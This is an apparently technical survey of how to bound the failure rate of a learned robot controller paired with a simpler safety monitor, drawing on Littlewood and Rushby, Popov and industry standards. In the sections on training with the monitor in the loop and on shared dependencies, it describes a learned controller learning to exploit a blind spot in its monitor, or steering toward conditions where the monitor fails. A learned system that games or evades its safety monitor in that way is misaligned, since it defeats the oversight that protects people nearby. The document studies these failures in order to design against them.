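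According to Popov and Strigini, a change in the main program can in principle move the coverage to any value between 0 and 1. A change is certain to help only if it corrects some errors and introduces no new ones. Retraining a neural network rarely meets this condition. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to sort computer communication sessions into harmless ones and attacks, then retrained it on twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but 784 of its roughly 1,700 errors after retraining were on sessions it had classified correctly before. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining a vehicle's camera network could likewise create errors in situations where its laser scanner also fails, although they did not test this.

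Coverage is also hard to measure in advance. Engineers often insert artificial faults and count how many the monitor catches. Popov and Strigini accept this method for faults that cosmic radiation causes in electronics, because a stronger radiation beam produces the same mix of faults more quickly. For design faults, nobody knows whether the inserted faults resemble real ones. For example, testing the limiter with commands of 2.5 metres per second on a dry track shows only how it handles that command in that place.

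Dividing the test into categories solves the problem only with the correct weights. If the engineer measures coverage separately on wet and dry floors, the correct weight for each floor is the share of the network's demands that occur there. Weighting by the time the robot spends on each floor introduces an error equal to the covariance between the network's failure rate and the monitor's coverage. That error can go in either direction, so the result can't be relied on as a cautious estimate.

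A designer who can list every type of demand could use the lowest coverage of any type. In the example, that would be 50%, so the monitor would miss at most 10 of the 20 demands after retraining. The limit holds for any mix of types, but it fails if a new network produces a type missing from the list.

### The chance that the monitor is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a valid way to multiply probabilities for the controller and the monitor. For the monitor, they estimate the probability that it contains any flaw that could ever make it fail, rather than how often it fails.

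The idea grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might reasonably have claimed that it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a part "possibly perfect". A perfect monitor, in their sense, never commits a critical failure. They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers have to add separately.

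Let *f* be the rate at which the controller breaks the envelope and *p* the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument then has five steps:

1. A demand goes unhandled if the controller breaks the envelope and the monitor misses it.
2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so a monitor that misses a demand must be imperfect. The chance that the controller fails and the monitor misses it therefore cannot exceed the chance that the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect.
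3. The chance that the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect equals the chance that the controller fails given an imperfect monitor, multiplied by *p*.
4. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the monitor's design, so it gives no information about whether the controller will fail in this particular hour. The controller's failure rate given an imperfect monitor is therefore still *f*.
5. The rate of unhandled demands is at most *f* × *p*.

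Step 4 would not work if it used the monitor's failures instead of its imperfection. If the limiter misses a demand in this hour, the floor is probably wet, and the network is then more likely to speed. A design flaw, however, is present whether the floor is wet or dry. The argument's drawback is that step 2 in effect assumes an imperfect monitor misses every demand.

Nobody knows *f* or *p* exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers were equally likely to have been careful or careless. Both *f* and *p* would be 0.0002 if the developers were careful and 0.0018 if they were careless. Each quantity then averages 0.001, and multiplying the averages gives 10⁻⁶. The average of the two possible products is 64% higher, because a bad controller tends to come with a bad monitor.

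For a backup system like the one at Sizewell, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability, *C*, that both systems share some fault, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the total probability of failure is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. With this value of *C*, even much better systems could not bring the total below 10⁻⁵.

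They consider the problem milder for a monitor that checks a simple safety property, because its design has little in common with that of a complex controller. They therefore treat the two estimates as independent and add a term only for shared equipment:

rate of unhandled demands ≤ *M*₁ + *F*A × *P*B1

*F*A is the assessor's estimate of the controller's failure rate, and *P*B1 is the estimated probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a demand. *M*₁ is the rate of unhandled demands caused by equipment the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

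### What the bound gives for the robot

Suppose the network breaks the speed limit once in 1,000 hours (*F*A = 10⁻³ per hour), the limiter has one chance in 1,000 of containing a flaw (*P*B1 = 10⁻³), and shared equipment contributes *M*₁ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. The bound is then 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 900 times lower than the rate without a limiter. Reducing *P*B1 to 10⁻⁴ would lower the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If *P*B1 is lower still, shared equipment accounts for most of the bound, and improving the limiter further achieves little.

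In the budget, one unhandled demand in 20 injured somebody. The 10⁻⁶ from the second term therefore causes 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, which equals the allowance for demands that a working monitor misses. But the network in the budget made a demand every ten hours, a hundred times as often as this one, so *P*B1 would have to be 10⁻⁵ to meet the same allowance. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software, so the robot needs a network that makes fewer demands as well as a good limiter.

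The bound also averages over two cases. There is a 99.9% chance that the limiter has no flaw, in which case only shared equipment matters and the rate is 10⁻⁷. Otherwise, every robot in the fleet has the same flaw and the rate could be as high as 10⁻³, or one unhandled demand every hour across a thousand robots. An operator may reasonably want more protection against the second case than a target based on the average provides.

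Littlewood and Rushby offer their result as a mathematical basis for the combinations of levels that ARP4754 allows in aircraft.

### Adding the cost of false trips

Littlewood and Rushby add false trips to the calculation by giving each kind of failure a cost:

risk per hour ≤ *c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F*A × *P*B1) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *F*B2 × *P*B2)

Here *c*₁ is the cost of an unhandled demand and *c*₂ the cost of a false trip, both assuming the worst outcome. *M*₂ is the rate of false trips from shared equipment. *P*B2 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes false trips, and *F*B2 is the rate of false trips if it has such a flaw.

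The controller's failure rate appears only in the first bracket. A monitor can miss a demand only when the controller creates one, but it can raise a false alarm at any time, so improving the controller does not reduce the risk from false alarms.

Suppose an unhandled demand costs €1 million and a false stop costs €50 in lost work. With the earlier figures, unhandled demands cost €1.10 per hour. If shared sensors cause a false stop every 100 hours, and the limiter has a 10% chance of a flaw that causes one every 10 hours, false stops average 0.02 per hour and cost €1 per hour. Without the limiter, speeding would cost €1,000 per hour, so the limiter is clearly worth having.

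If the machine were a humanoid that fell at every false stop, and each fall cost €20,000, the same false trips would cost €400 per hour and cancel a large part of the benefit. Where false trips are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *P*B2 may have to be as low as one in a million. But a *P*B2 of around one in 1,000 may be enough if many representative tests produce no false trip, because such results show that *F*B2 is low even if the monitor has a flaw.

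### Training with the monitor in the loop

Littlewood and Rushby had a conventionally engineered main controller in mind. Programmers do not adjust such a controller to exploit flaws in its monitor, but training can have this effect. Suppose the warehouse trains its network with the limiter running, rewards fast deliveries and penalises every intervention. Unless the limiter has a flaw, the network can avoid the penalty only by keeping to the limit. A blind spot on wet ramps would let the network also avoid the penalty by speeding there.

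Step 4 of the argument then fails, because a flaw in the limiter makes the network more likely to speed. The calculation must use the network's failure rate when the limiter is flawed, not its average rate. Suppose the network breaks the limit once in 1,000 hours if it trained with a perfect limiter, but once in 10 hours if it trained with a flawed one. With *P*B1 still at 10⁻³, the bound rises to 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁴ per hour, some 90 times higher than before. An assessor who used the average rate would hardly notice a difference, because a flawed limiter is so unlikely that the average rises only from 0.001 to 0.0011.

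The warehouse could guard against this by measuring the robot's speed with an instrument that neither the limiter nor the training uses, such as a ceiling camera. If that instrument shows that the trained network speeds no more than once in 1,000 hours, the figure holds even if the limiter has a flaw. Training in a simulation without the limiter would also break the connection, but retraining on the limiter's logs would restore it.

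A perfect limiter can also affect training. If interventions carry no penalty, the network may learn to command full speed everywhere and let the limiter clip the command. The multiplication is still valid, but *F*A becomes too large for the bound to be useful. At ten demands an hour, a *P*B1 of 10⁻³ gives one unhandled demand per 100 hours.

The term for shared equipment needs the same attention. Suppose the limiter slows the robot near people but relies on the network to detect them. If a tenth of the network's failures happen because it did not detect someone, *M*₁ is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour. Even with flawless logic, the limiter would then leave demands unhandled at 100 times the rate given by the second term of the original example.

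### When the monitor has a known flaw

The estimate *P*B1 makes sense only while nobody has found a flaw in the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection, and that the developers must then replace the whole monitor. If they keep it, *P*B1 is 1 and the bound becomes *M*₁ + *F*A, so the monitor no longer lowers the bound.

Taken literally, this rules out the warehouse limiter, since everybody knows that a wheel sensor cannot detect a skid. The designer can get around the problem by claiming less. The claim would be that the limiter always brakes when the measured wheel speed reaches 1.5 metres per second. Demands that do not show up in the wheel speed then need a term of their own:

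rate of unhandled demands ≤ *M*₁ + *F*in × *P*B1 + *F*out

*F*in is the rate of demands that the measured property reveals, and *F*out is the rate of demands that it does not reveal. If the robot skids in 1 of every 10,000 demands, as in the budget, *F*out is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the total rises only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. If a retrained network makes the same number of demands but skids in 1% of them, *F*out is 10⁻⁵ and the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing *P*B1 tenfold would then lower the total by only 8%.

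The probability that the monitor is imperfect cannot include the skids. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the property a monitor checks is a model of the real danger, and the model fits better on some occasions than on others. Wheel speed, for example, is a good measure of the robot's speed on a dry floor and a poor one on ice. Perfection has to be the same on every occasion, or step 4 fails. How well the property fits the hazard is therefore a matter of reliability, and an engineer has to estimate it from the demands that occur. Littlewood and Rushby add that a monitor can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm, as happened in an aircraft incident they discuss.

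Popov and Strigini's objection applies again here, because the fit depends on which demands the controller makes. Retraining the network can change *F*out completely, although it does not affect a valid claim about the limiter's logic if that claim covers every command a network could send. The designer can make the fit depend less on the controller's demands by measuring something closer to the hazard, such as speed over the ground instead of wheel speed. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored property from the safety case rather than the detailed software requirements, because the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves.

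### Bounds from partial knowledge

The calculations so far need a single estimate for each quantity and an argument that the estimates are independent. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a later method that needs only a separate statement of confidence about each part. The assessor multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts. If an assessor is 95% sure that the network breaks the limit less than once in 1,000 hours, and 90% sure that the limiter's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻³, the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the product is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. This holds however the two beliefs are related, because the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one of the claims is wrong.

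The rule does not cover the other 15% of cases. If the limiter caught nothing in those cases and the network still made one demand per 1,000 hours, the average rate would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 150 times the claimed figure.

A second paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, deals with pairs in which neither part can claim perfection. It began with engineers who needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for a protection system. They multiplied 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻² and argued that these figures were cautious enough to make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo replace that hope with a number *d*, the assessor's doubt that the two parts fail together no more often than independence predicts. If *p*A is the smaller of the two failure probabilities, then

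*P*(both fail) ≤ (1 − *d*) × *p*A*p*B + *d* × *p*A

The last term covers the worst case, in which the second part fails whenever the first does.

For the robot, each hour counts as one trial. If the network breaks the limit in 1 hour out of 1,000 and the limiter misses 1 demand in 1,000 when tested separately, multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A doubt of 10% raises the bound to 10⁻⁴, almost all of which comes from the doubt. After 2,000 trials without a joint failure, the bound falls to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the doubt to under 4%.

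Stricter targets require far more evidence. With failure probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, an assessor who starts with a 10% doubt needs 43,667 trials without a joint failure to support a claim of 10⁻⁶. With a 1% doubt, 1,055 are enough. If the warehouse retrains its network every week and restarts the count each time, it would need about 260 robots running continuously to collect 43,667 hours before the next version.

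The right source for the doubt figure is also unclear. Littlewood and Povyakalo looked at a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote many versions of one program. In 23 of 162 pairs, a statistical test indicated that the programs failed together more often than independence predicts, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. The task was not a real safety application, and Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no published data from systems in service. They see the method mainly as a way for regulators to challenge a claim by working out how little doubt its author must have.

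*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, allows one part to be "quasi-perfect" rather than perfect, meaning that it can have a tiny but nonzero probability of failure. With a learned controller, this loses an advantage of assuming perfection, because even a tiny failure probability depends on the demands that the monitor receives.

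Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a more serious difficulty in combining Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions with operating experience. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the controller. Suppose the network breaks the speed limit once and the limiter stops the robot. Under that assumption, an imperfect limiter would have missed the failure, so the limiter must be perfect. An assessor who updates the model with this one success would conclude that the system can never fail.

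If the network made a demand every ten hours, an assessor would reach this absurd conclusion within a day or so. Popov proves that the assumptions stay cautious after a period in which neither part fails, but he cannot guarantee this once failures occur. The bound is therefore suitable for judging the robot before it enters service, but the assessor should not use a record of successful interventions to tighten it.

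If the limiter misses a demand when nobody is nearby, no accident is recorded, but the probability that the limiter is perfect falls to zero. The warehouse therefore needs to record the network's demands and the limiter's responses separately. To learn anything from the demands that the limiter catches, the assessor also needs a model in which a flawed limiter catches some types of demand and misses others. Building that model requires knowing which types the network can produce.

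## What can be assumed about faults in a learned controller

Engineers who build fault-tolerant equipment write a fault assumption, which states the component failures that the rest of the system must withstand, and design for those. They rarely list every error a component could make. A fault assumption is hard to write for a learned controller because nobody has a complete account of what the controller should do or of the types of error it can make.

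### What a fault assumption does

Kopetz (2004) calls the full set of these assumptions the fault hypothesis and describes it as the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. It separates the faults the design covers from those it does not.

The assumption can be wrong. In 1992 David Powell, of the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, introduced assumption coverage, the probability that the assumption holds when a component fails. (A monitor's coverage, the share of demands it handles, is a different quantity.) Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, gives the relation

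*P*(system works) = *P*(system works if the assumption holds) × *P*(assumption holds) + *ε*

where *ε* is the small chance that the system works even though the assumption is false. Apart from that bit of luck, a flawless design is only as dependable as its assumptions.

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot assumes that a broken speed sensor always goes silent, and builds a self-test that checks only for silence. If 5% of sensor failures leave the reading stuck instead, the assumption coverage is 95%. The sensor in the budget fails 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, so stuck readings occur 6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Nearly every undetected breakdown ends in an injury, so stuck readings alone would exceed the 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour allowed for all breakdowns.

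A weaker assumption is more likely to hold, but it costs more to design for. Powell compares computers that fail only by stopping with computers that can fail arbitrarily, for instance by sending different values to different neighbours. Tolerating one failure takes two computers if they only stop, but four if they can do anything. In his example, each computer fails once in five years on average and the mission lasts ten hours. The chance that the system fails during the mission is then roughly as follows:

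| Share of failures that are not a clean stop | Two computers, designed for clean stops | Four computers, designed for arbitrary failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the last row, the cautious design is about three times worse, because four computers give more opportunities for two to fail. Designers therefore need a figure for how components fail. For hardware, they can get one by introducing faults on purpose and recording what happens (fault injection). *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes how to combine such results with the rate at which faults occur in service.

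### Why learned components resist one

Mariani (2023) notes in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that IEC 61508 defines a failure partly as operation "in any way other than as required". This definition works better for the speed limiter, which has to brake at 1.5 metres per second, than for a network that has to drive sensibly. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians on the road, and raises the question of how anyone could define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair.

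Without a full requirement, engineers have tried other ways to define a fault. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, sorts the causes of learned-model failures into three traditional categories: physical faults, development faults and faulty interactions with the surroundings. Most faults, however, do not correspond to a recognisable set of inputs. Engineers can often tell when an image comes from outside the intended conditions, but they can seldom find the ordinary-looking images that will trigger a flaw left by training. The paper therefore works with "data threats", inputs that could cause a failure, and accepts that some threats do no harm and some failures have no matching input.

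*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) starts from an incident instead. An investigator changes the values of chosen parts inside a robot's network and checks whether the incident would still have happened. The replacement values must be ones that some real history of observations could produce. This method identifies what caused one incident, but a designer needs to know about future incidents.

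Traditional failure categories do not narrow the possibilities much either. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, list five prompts that analysts use for software: a message may be missing, sent when it should not be, early, late, or wrong in value. A simple timer can catch a late or missing speed command, but most of the errors that matter in a steering network are wrong values, and that category includes every wrong speed in every situation. Fenn and colleagues think AI may need additional prompts, which they leave to future work.

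The errors also differ from random breakdowns because many trained networks give the same output whenever they receive the same input. A network that mistakes a shiny floor for an open aisle may do so on every pass, and so may every robot running the same version. This fits TR 5469's definition of a systematic failure, one that only a change to the design or process can remove. An engineer can correct a wrong wheel diameter without affecting anything else, but retraining a network with data added to reduce one risk can disturb how it handles others.

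Even sensible behavior between a network's training examples is an assumption. The National Academies describe it as a form of smoothness, meaning that the response to an input between two examples should lie between the two correct responses. They cite a system that learned to tell bears from dogs by detecting snow in the background. It would have passed any test in which the bears stood in snow.

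### Fault models in TR 5469

Clause 11.5 of TR 5469 defines a fault model as a simplified account of the effects that are likely to cause errors. Engineers describe the system's elements, identify how each can fail and trace the consequences by simulation or by hand. If they do this for every element, the analysis is complete at the chosen level of detail.

For machine learning, the clause tells engineers to consider the data sets, the model, the learning process, and the connection between the machine-learning and safety life cycles. It lists no failure modes or failure rates for them. The document is more specific about the computer that runs the network, for which it refers engineers to established hardware fault models. They can also deliberately alter individual weights in a network to imitate memory errors, and published studies have found deep networks fairly resistant to these. Such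 a test shows how damage affects the trained network, but not whether the network was trained well.

The clause also recommends applying failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method of asking how each item could fail and what would follow, to the training process. For the warehouse network, the analysis might include these entries:

| Step | What could go wrong | Possible effect on the limiter |
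|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Nobody records driving on wet ramps | More skids, which the wheel sensor cannot detect |
| Labelling | An annotator marks shiny floor as open aisle | Repeated speeding in one place |
| Training | The reward counts deliveries and ignores interventions | Constant demands, because the network leaves speed control to the limiter |
| Release | A technician installs an untested version | An unknown demand rate |

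The warehouse can use the table to help prevent errors and to choose conditions for testing the limiter. The table does not show that the network will fail only in these ways. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on fault models, causal models and classes of root cause.

A designer who cannot list a learned controller's faults can still make assumptions about their effects. Five are plausible for a bounded controller, and each would change the budget differently.

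### Any command the actuators allow

The most cautious assumption is that the network may send any command at any time, and that only the motors and brakes limit how the machine responds. The warehouse can then install or retrain any network without revising this part of the safety case.

In return, the permitted PFH falls from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. A network that may speed at any moment will soon do so after the limiter breaks, so the designer must count every breakdown as an injury. The allowance of 1 missed demand in 100,000 also stops being useful, because the number of demands is no longer limited. The limiter has to handle every demand within its scope, and only a proof can establish that it does.

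The evidence for the assumption is good. Engineers can measure the robot's top speed and acceleration on a track and check that the network has no connection through which it could alter the limiter, so the assumption coverage should be close to 1.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build a design on this basis for detecting obstacles in front of a car, and assume nothing about how the learned part works. Their proof that the car always takes a permitted action needs three other conditions:

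- any action that passes the safety check really is safe;
- the car starts in its safe set, and the safety layer can always keep it there;
- the safety software is operating within the conditions for which its designers validated it.

The network's behaviour can affect whether these conditions hold, although none of them concerns its internal workings. The assumption covers the commands the network sends, but the network or its surroundings can defeat the monitor in at least three other ways.

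The limiter can share a source of information with the learned controller, for example when both use the same wheel sensor or when the limiter relies on the network to detect people. Assuming that the network could issue any command does not protect against errors in its other outputs if the limiter relies on them.

The network's actions also determine which situations the monitor must handle. Suppose a separation monitor needs 2.43 metres to stop the robot before it reaches a person. The network keeps the robot to 1.5 metres per second but drives it close along the shelving, where a person stepping out of a gap first becomes visible at 1.5 metres. The robot cannot stop in time, even though no command has broken a limit and every part of the monitor works. To stop in time, it would have had to pass the gap at less than 0.9 metres per second. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* describes the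 same mechanism from the investigator's perspective, in which each action affects later observations, so part of a network can contribute to an accident through a much earlier action.

The designer can extend the envelope to include a lower speed near blind corners, but only after recognizing that blind corners matter. Published proofs often leave this kind of condition vague. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on controlled physical systems. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only for certain starting conditions. The papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and rarely stated those about neural components.

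Finally, arbitrary commands can wear out the monitor. At one demand a minute, the brake in the budget would reach its 22,500 operations in 375 hours. Until then, its dangerous failure rate would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over 5,000 times the permitted PFH. The designer therefore still needs a lockout after repeated demands, even though assuming arbitrary commands was supposed to make the network's behaviour irrelevant.

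### Commands bounded in size or rate of change

A designer might assume that the network's commands stay within a certain range or change only gradually. This assumption mainly allows shorter distances, because the robot then cannot gain much speed while the limiter reacts.

Suppose the limiter takes 0.1 seconds to act. If the network can command an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the robot reaches 1.9 metres per second before the brake closes, and the protective distance from a person is 3.11 metres. If the network can command only 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot reaches 1.55 metres per second and the distance is 2.51 metres. The robot could then work 60 centimetres closer to people with the same limiter and brake.

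Tests of the network give weak support for a bound on how fast its command can change. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel drastically changed a network's output, so similar images do not guarantee similar commands. A simpler approach is to add a few lines of conventional code after the network that limit how fast the command may change. The bound then holds for any network, but the code becomes part of the monitor and must be as reliable as the rest of it.

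The bound can hold and still fail to prevent harm. A robot that gains only 0.5 metres per second each second still reaches a dangerous speed in a few seconds, and a small steering error is enough to make it hit someone standing beside its path. Fenn and colleagues similarly say that checking that an output is within range may be necessary but may not show that the output is safe in context.

### A bounded demand rate

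The budget already contains this assumption, since it allows one demand every ten hours. That rate is why the permitted PFH is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, fifty times the 5 × 10⁻⁸ that applies to arbitrary commands.

Demands are frequent enough that an engineer can estimate their rate by counting them. If one robot makes 80 demands in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1 per hour. This calculation assumes that demands arrive independently at a steady rate, which is doubtful for a network. Suppose the network always speeds on one type of shiny floor and nowhere else, and the robot crosses such a floor once every ten hours. If the warehouse lays the same floor in a busy aisle, the robot may cross it every five minutes. The demand rate then rises to 12 per hour, 120 times the budgeted figure, even though the network has not changed.

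The lockout described earlier, which triggers after 20 interventions in 100 hours, would enforce the limit. In the busy aisle, it would trigger after an hour and 40 minutes. The lockout is stronger evidence than any past record because it does not depend on the future resembling the past. However, its counter records only the demands the limiter detects, so it would not register an increase in skids.

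### Failures unrelated to the monitor's own

If the network's errors are independent of the limiter's failures, engineers can test the limiter by itself and multiply its miss rate by the demand rate. A link between the two can raise the miss rate fifty-fold, as the wet-floor example showed. Littlewood and Rushby's independence proof avoids the assumption, but only by reasoning about whether the monitor has any flaw at all.

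The usual evidence is an analysis of what the two parts share. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph in which each arrow shows that one function depends on another and gives the probability that a fault passes along it. They call a function independent of the obstacle detector if no chain of arrows leads from either one to the other. By this definition, lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, although both use the same sensor inputs.

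The definition rules out errors that pass from one function to the other, but dirt on a shared sensor could still affect both. The design would have to exclude such dirt through its condition on validated operation. The graph must also be free of loops, which suits software that passes data from sensors to controls. But the car's movements create a loop outside the software, because each one changes what the sensors receive next. A network could therefore steer the car towards the conditions in which the monitor performs worst, even though the graph shows no connection between the network and the monitor.

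Separate sensors based on different physical principles reduce the problem. Joint testing in fog, glare and rain can reveal links that the drawings omit, but a test that finds none covers only the conditions tried.

### Behaviour unchanged by updates

Evidence from one version of a network is much more valuable if it still applies to the next. Suppose 100 robots run without a break and independent measurements find no missed demands. After one week, engineers can be 95% confident that missed demands occur less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. After 26 weeks, the figure is 6.9 × 10⁻⁶. A warehouse that retrains every week can use the second figure only if retraining leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged. Even then, it would need about three and a half years without a missed demand to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below the 10⁻⁶ per hour that the budget allows.

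*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) points out that even for ordinary software, the general standard, IEC 61508, lets engineers estimate failure probabilities from operating history only if the software has not changed at all. Retraining a network may change millions of its parameters, so under this rule the old version's history could not be used to estimate the new version's failure probability.

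A learned controller's faults can be assumed to stay the same if its network is frozen, and a technician can confirm that the network hasn't changed by comparing the stored file with the approved one. Comparing an old and a new version on recorded data gives weaker support for this assumption, because the recordings come from situations that the old version steered the machine into. Experiments have found new errors after retraining even when overall accuracy improved. ISO/PAS 8800 accordingly lists re-validation and re-approval alongside retraining.

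A frozen network can also become less reliable. TR 5469 warns that training data are biased towards the conditions at the time of training, so new packaging or brighter lamps could raise the demand rate without any update. The warehouse then has to either keep a network that fits its surroundings less and less well or replace it with one that has almost no track record.

### Designing for the worst or estimating what is likely

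Engineers disagree about how much to rely on such assumptions. Some design for arbitrary behaviour by the learned controller and accept that the machine will be slower or stop more often. Others try to estimate the probability that the controller will fail, or to check during operation that the assumptions still hold.

Bansal and colleagues belong mainly to the first group, and their work shows a drawback of the cautious approach. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses a conventional laser-based detector that is certain to find an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If, for example, *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle half a metre high from 20 metres away, but one 30 centimetres high only from 10 metres. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared could travel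 at 12.6 metres per second in the first case but only 8.9 in the second, before allowing for delay. The car must keep to these limits even if its learned detector can recognise both obstacles from 100 metres.

The earlier design also responds to every missed obstacle with a full stop. Synergistic Simplex first sends the violated limit to the learned part and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and otherwise takes the fallback action. This recovers some performance without assuming the network is correct, because the same check applies to both plans. The design also lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection, which safety standards normally prohibit. This requires the analysis of fault propagation, so the design loses some of the simplicity of assuming nothing about the network's faults.

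Those who prefer estimates argue that safety engineering already works with probabilities. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies the idea to a proximity alert. Its fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident, includes insufficient performance of the learned component alongside hardware failures, each with a share of the permitted probability.

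It is difficult to put a figure on how often a learned controller will fail. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a classifier's error as the total probability, in actual use, of the inputs it gets wrong, and treat this as equivalent to a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The figure applies only while the mix of inputs stays the same. Training may also be unable to remove part of the error, for example where two people would label the same image differently. Bensalem and colleagues consider ultra-high reliability unlikely for learned models, and say that failures are too easy to find for anyone to claim that such a model might be perfect.

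Kaindl and Kramer propose using an upper bound on the error rather than the measured error. The bound adds a margin that depends on the model's complexity and the amount of data, and engineers add data until the bound is low enough for the hazard calculation. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the available bounds were orders of magnitude above the measured errors. They also warn that adding difficult cases to the training data can undermine the statistics, which require training and test data to come from the same source. In 2023 Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components. One group had claimed to determine them for an aviation system but had withheld the details of its method.

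Recent work tries to make the estimates depend on current conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) gives each learned component a contract. The contract assumes a certain distribution of weather or lighting, states how likely the component is to behave safely in each situation, and changes as field data arrive. The method has so far been evaluated only on a single component, and combining several contracts remains future work. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) studies vehicles that drive in convoy and looks for differences between their current inputs and the training data. It feeds the result into a probabilistic model of what could cause an accident, so the estimated risk changes during the journey.

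### Monitoring the assumptions themselves

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from a proof made before the machine enters service and ask whether its assumptions still hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, using two learned sonar components and a neural controller. The proof rests on assumptions that include these six:

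- the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers;
- it moves as the model predicts;
- the error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a bound;
- so does the error in the measured position of the pipeline;
- the detector misses no obstacle;
- the detector reports no obstacle that is absent.

The assumption about missed obstacles matters only when the vehicle has detected nothing, and those about false reports and distance errors matter only when it has detected an obstacle. (The formula printed in the paper swaps missed and false detections, contrary to this explanation.) A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and a calculation then combines the relevant probabilities. The result is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a broken assumption does not always lead to an accident.

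Combining the probabilities is hard because the assumptions are related. Murky water can cause missed obstacles, false reports and wrong distances at once. If four assumptions must all hold and each has a probability of 99%, multiplying gives 96.1%, while the true figure could lie anywhere between 96% and 99%. Multiplying introduces little error here, but it is far more misleading where two parts must both fail before harm occurs, as with the network and its limiter. A follow-up paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), still treated the assumptions as independent once the conditions are known, and mentioned a statistical tool for modelling their dependence.

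These confidence figures are also far too low for the warehouse budget. A limiter that may miss only 1 demand in 100,000 cannot rely on a condition that holds with 96% probability. The monitors cannot observe the true distance to an obstacle, so they must infer it, sometimes from a network's reported confidence in its own answer. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues also leave open how the vehicle should react when confidence drops.

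*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. Because designers cannot anticipate every condition, it proposes turning the properties they have verified into monitors and limits that operate while the machine runs. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, could help draft the rules during design but would play no part in the monitor's operation.

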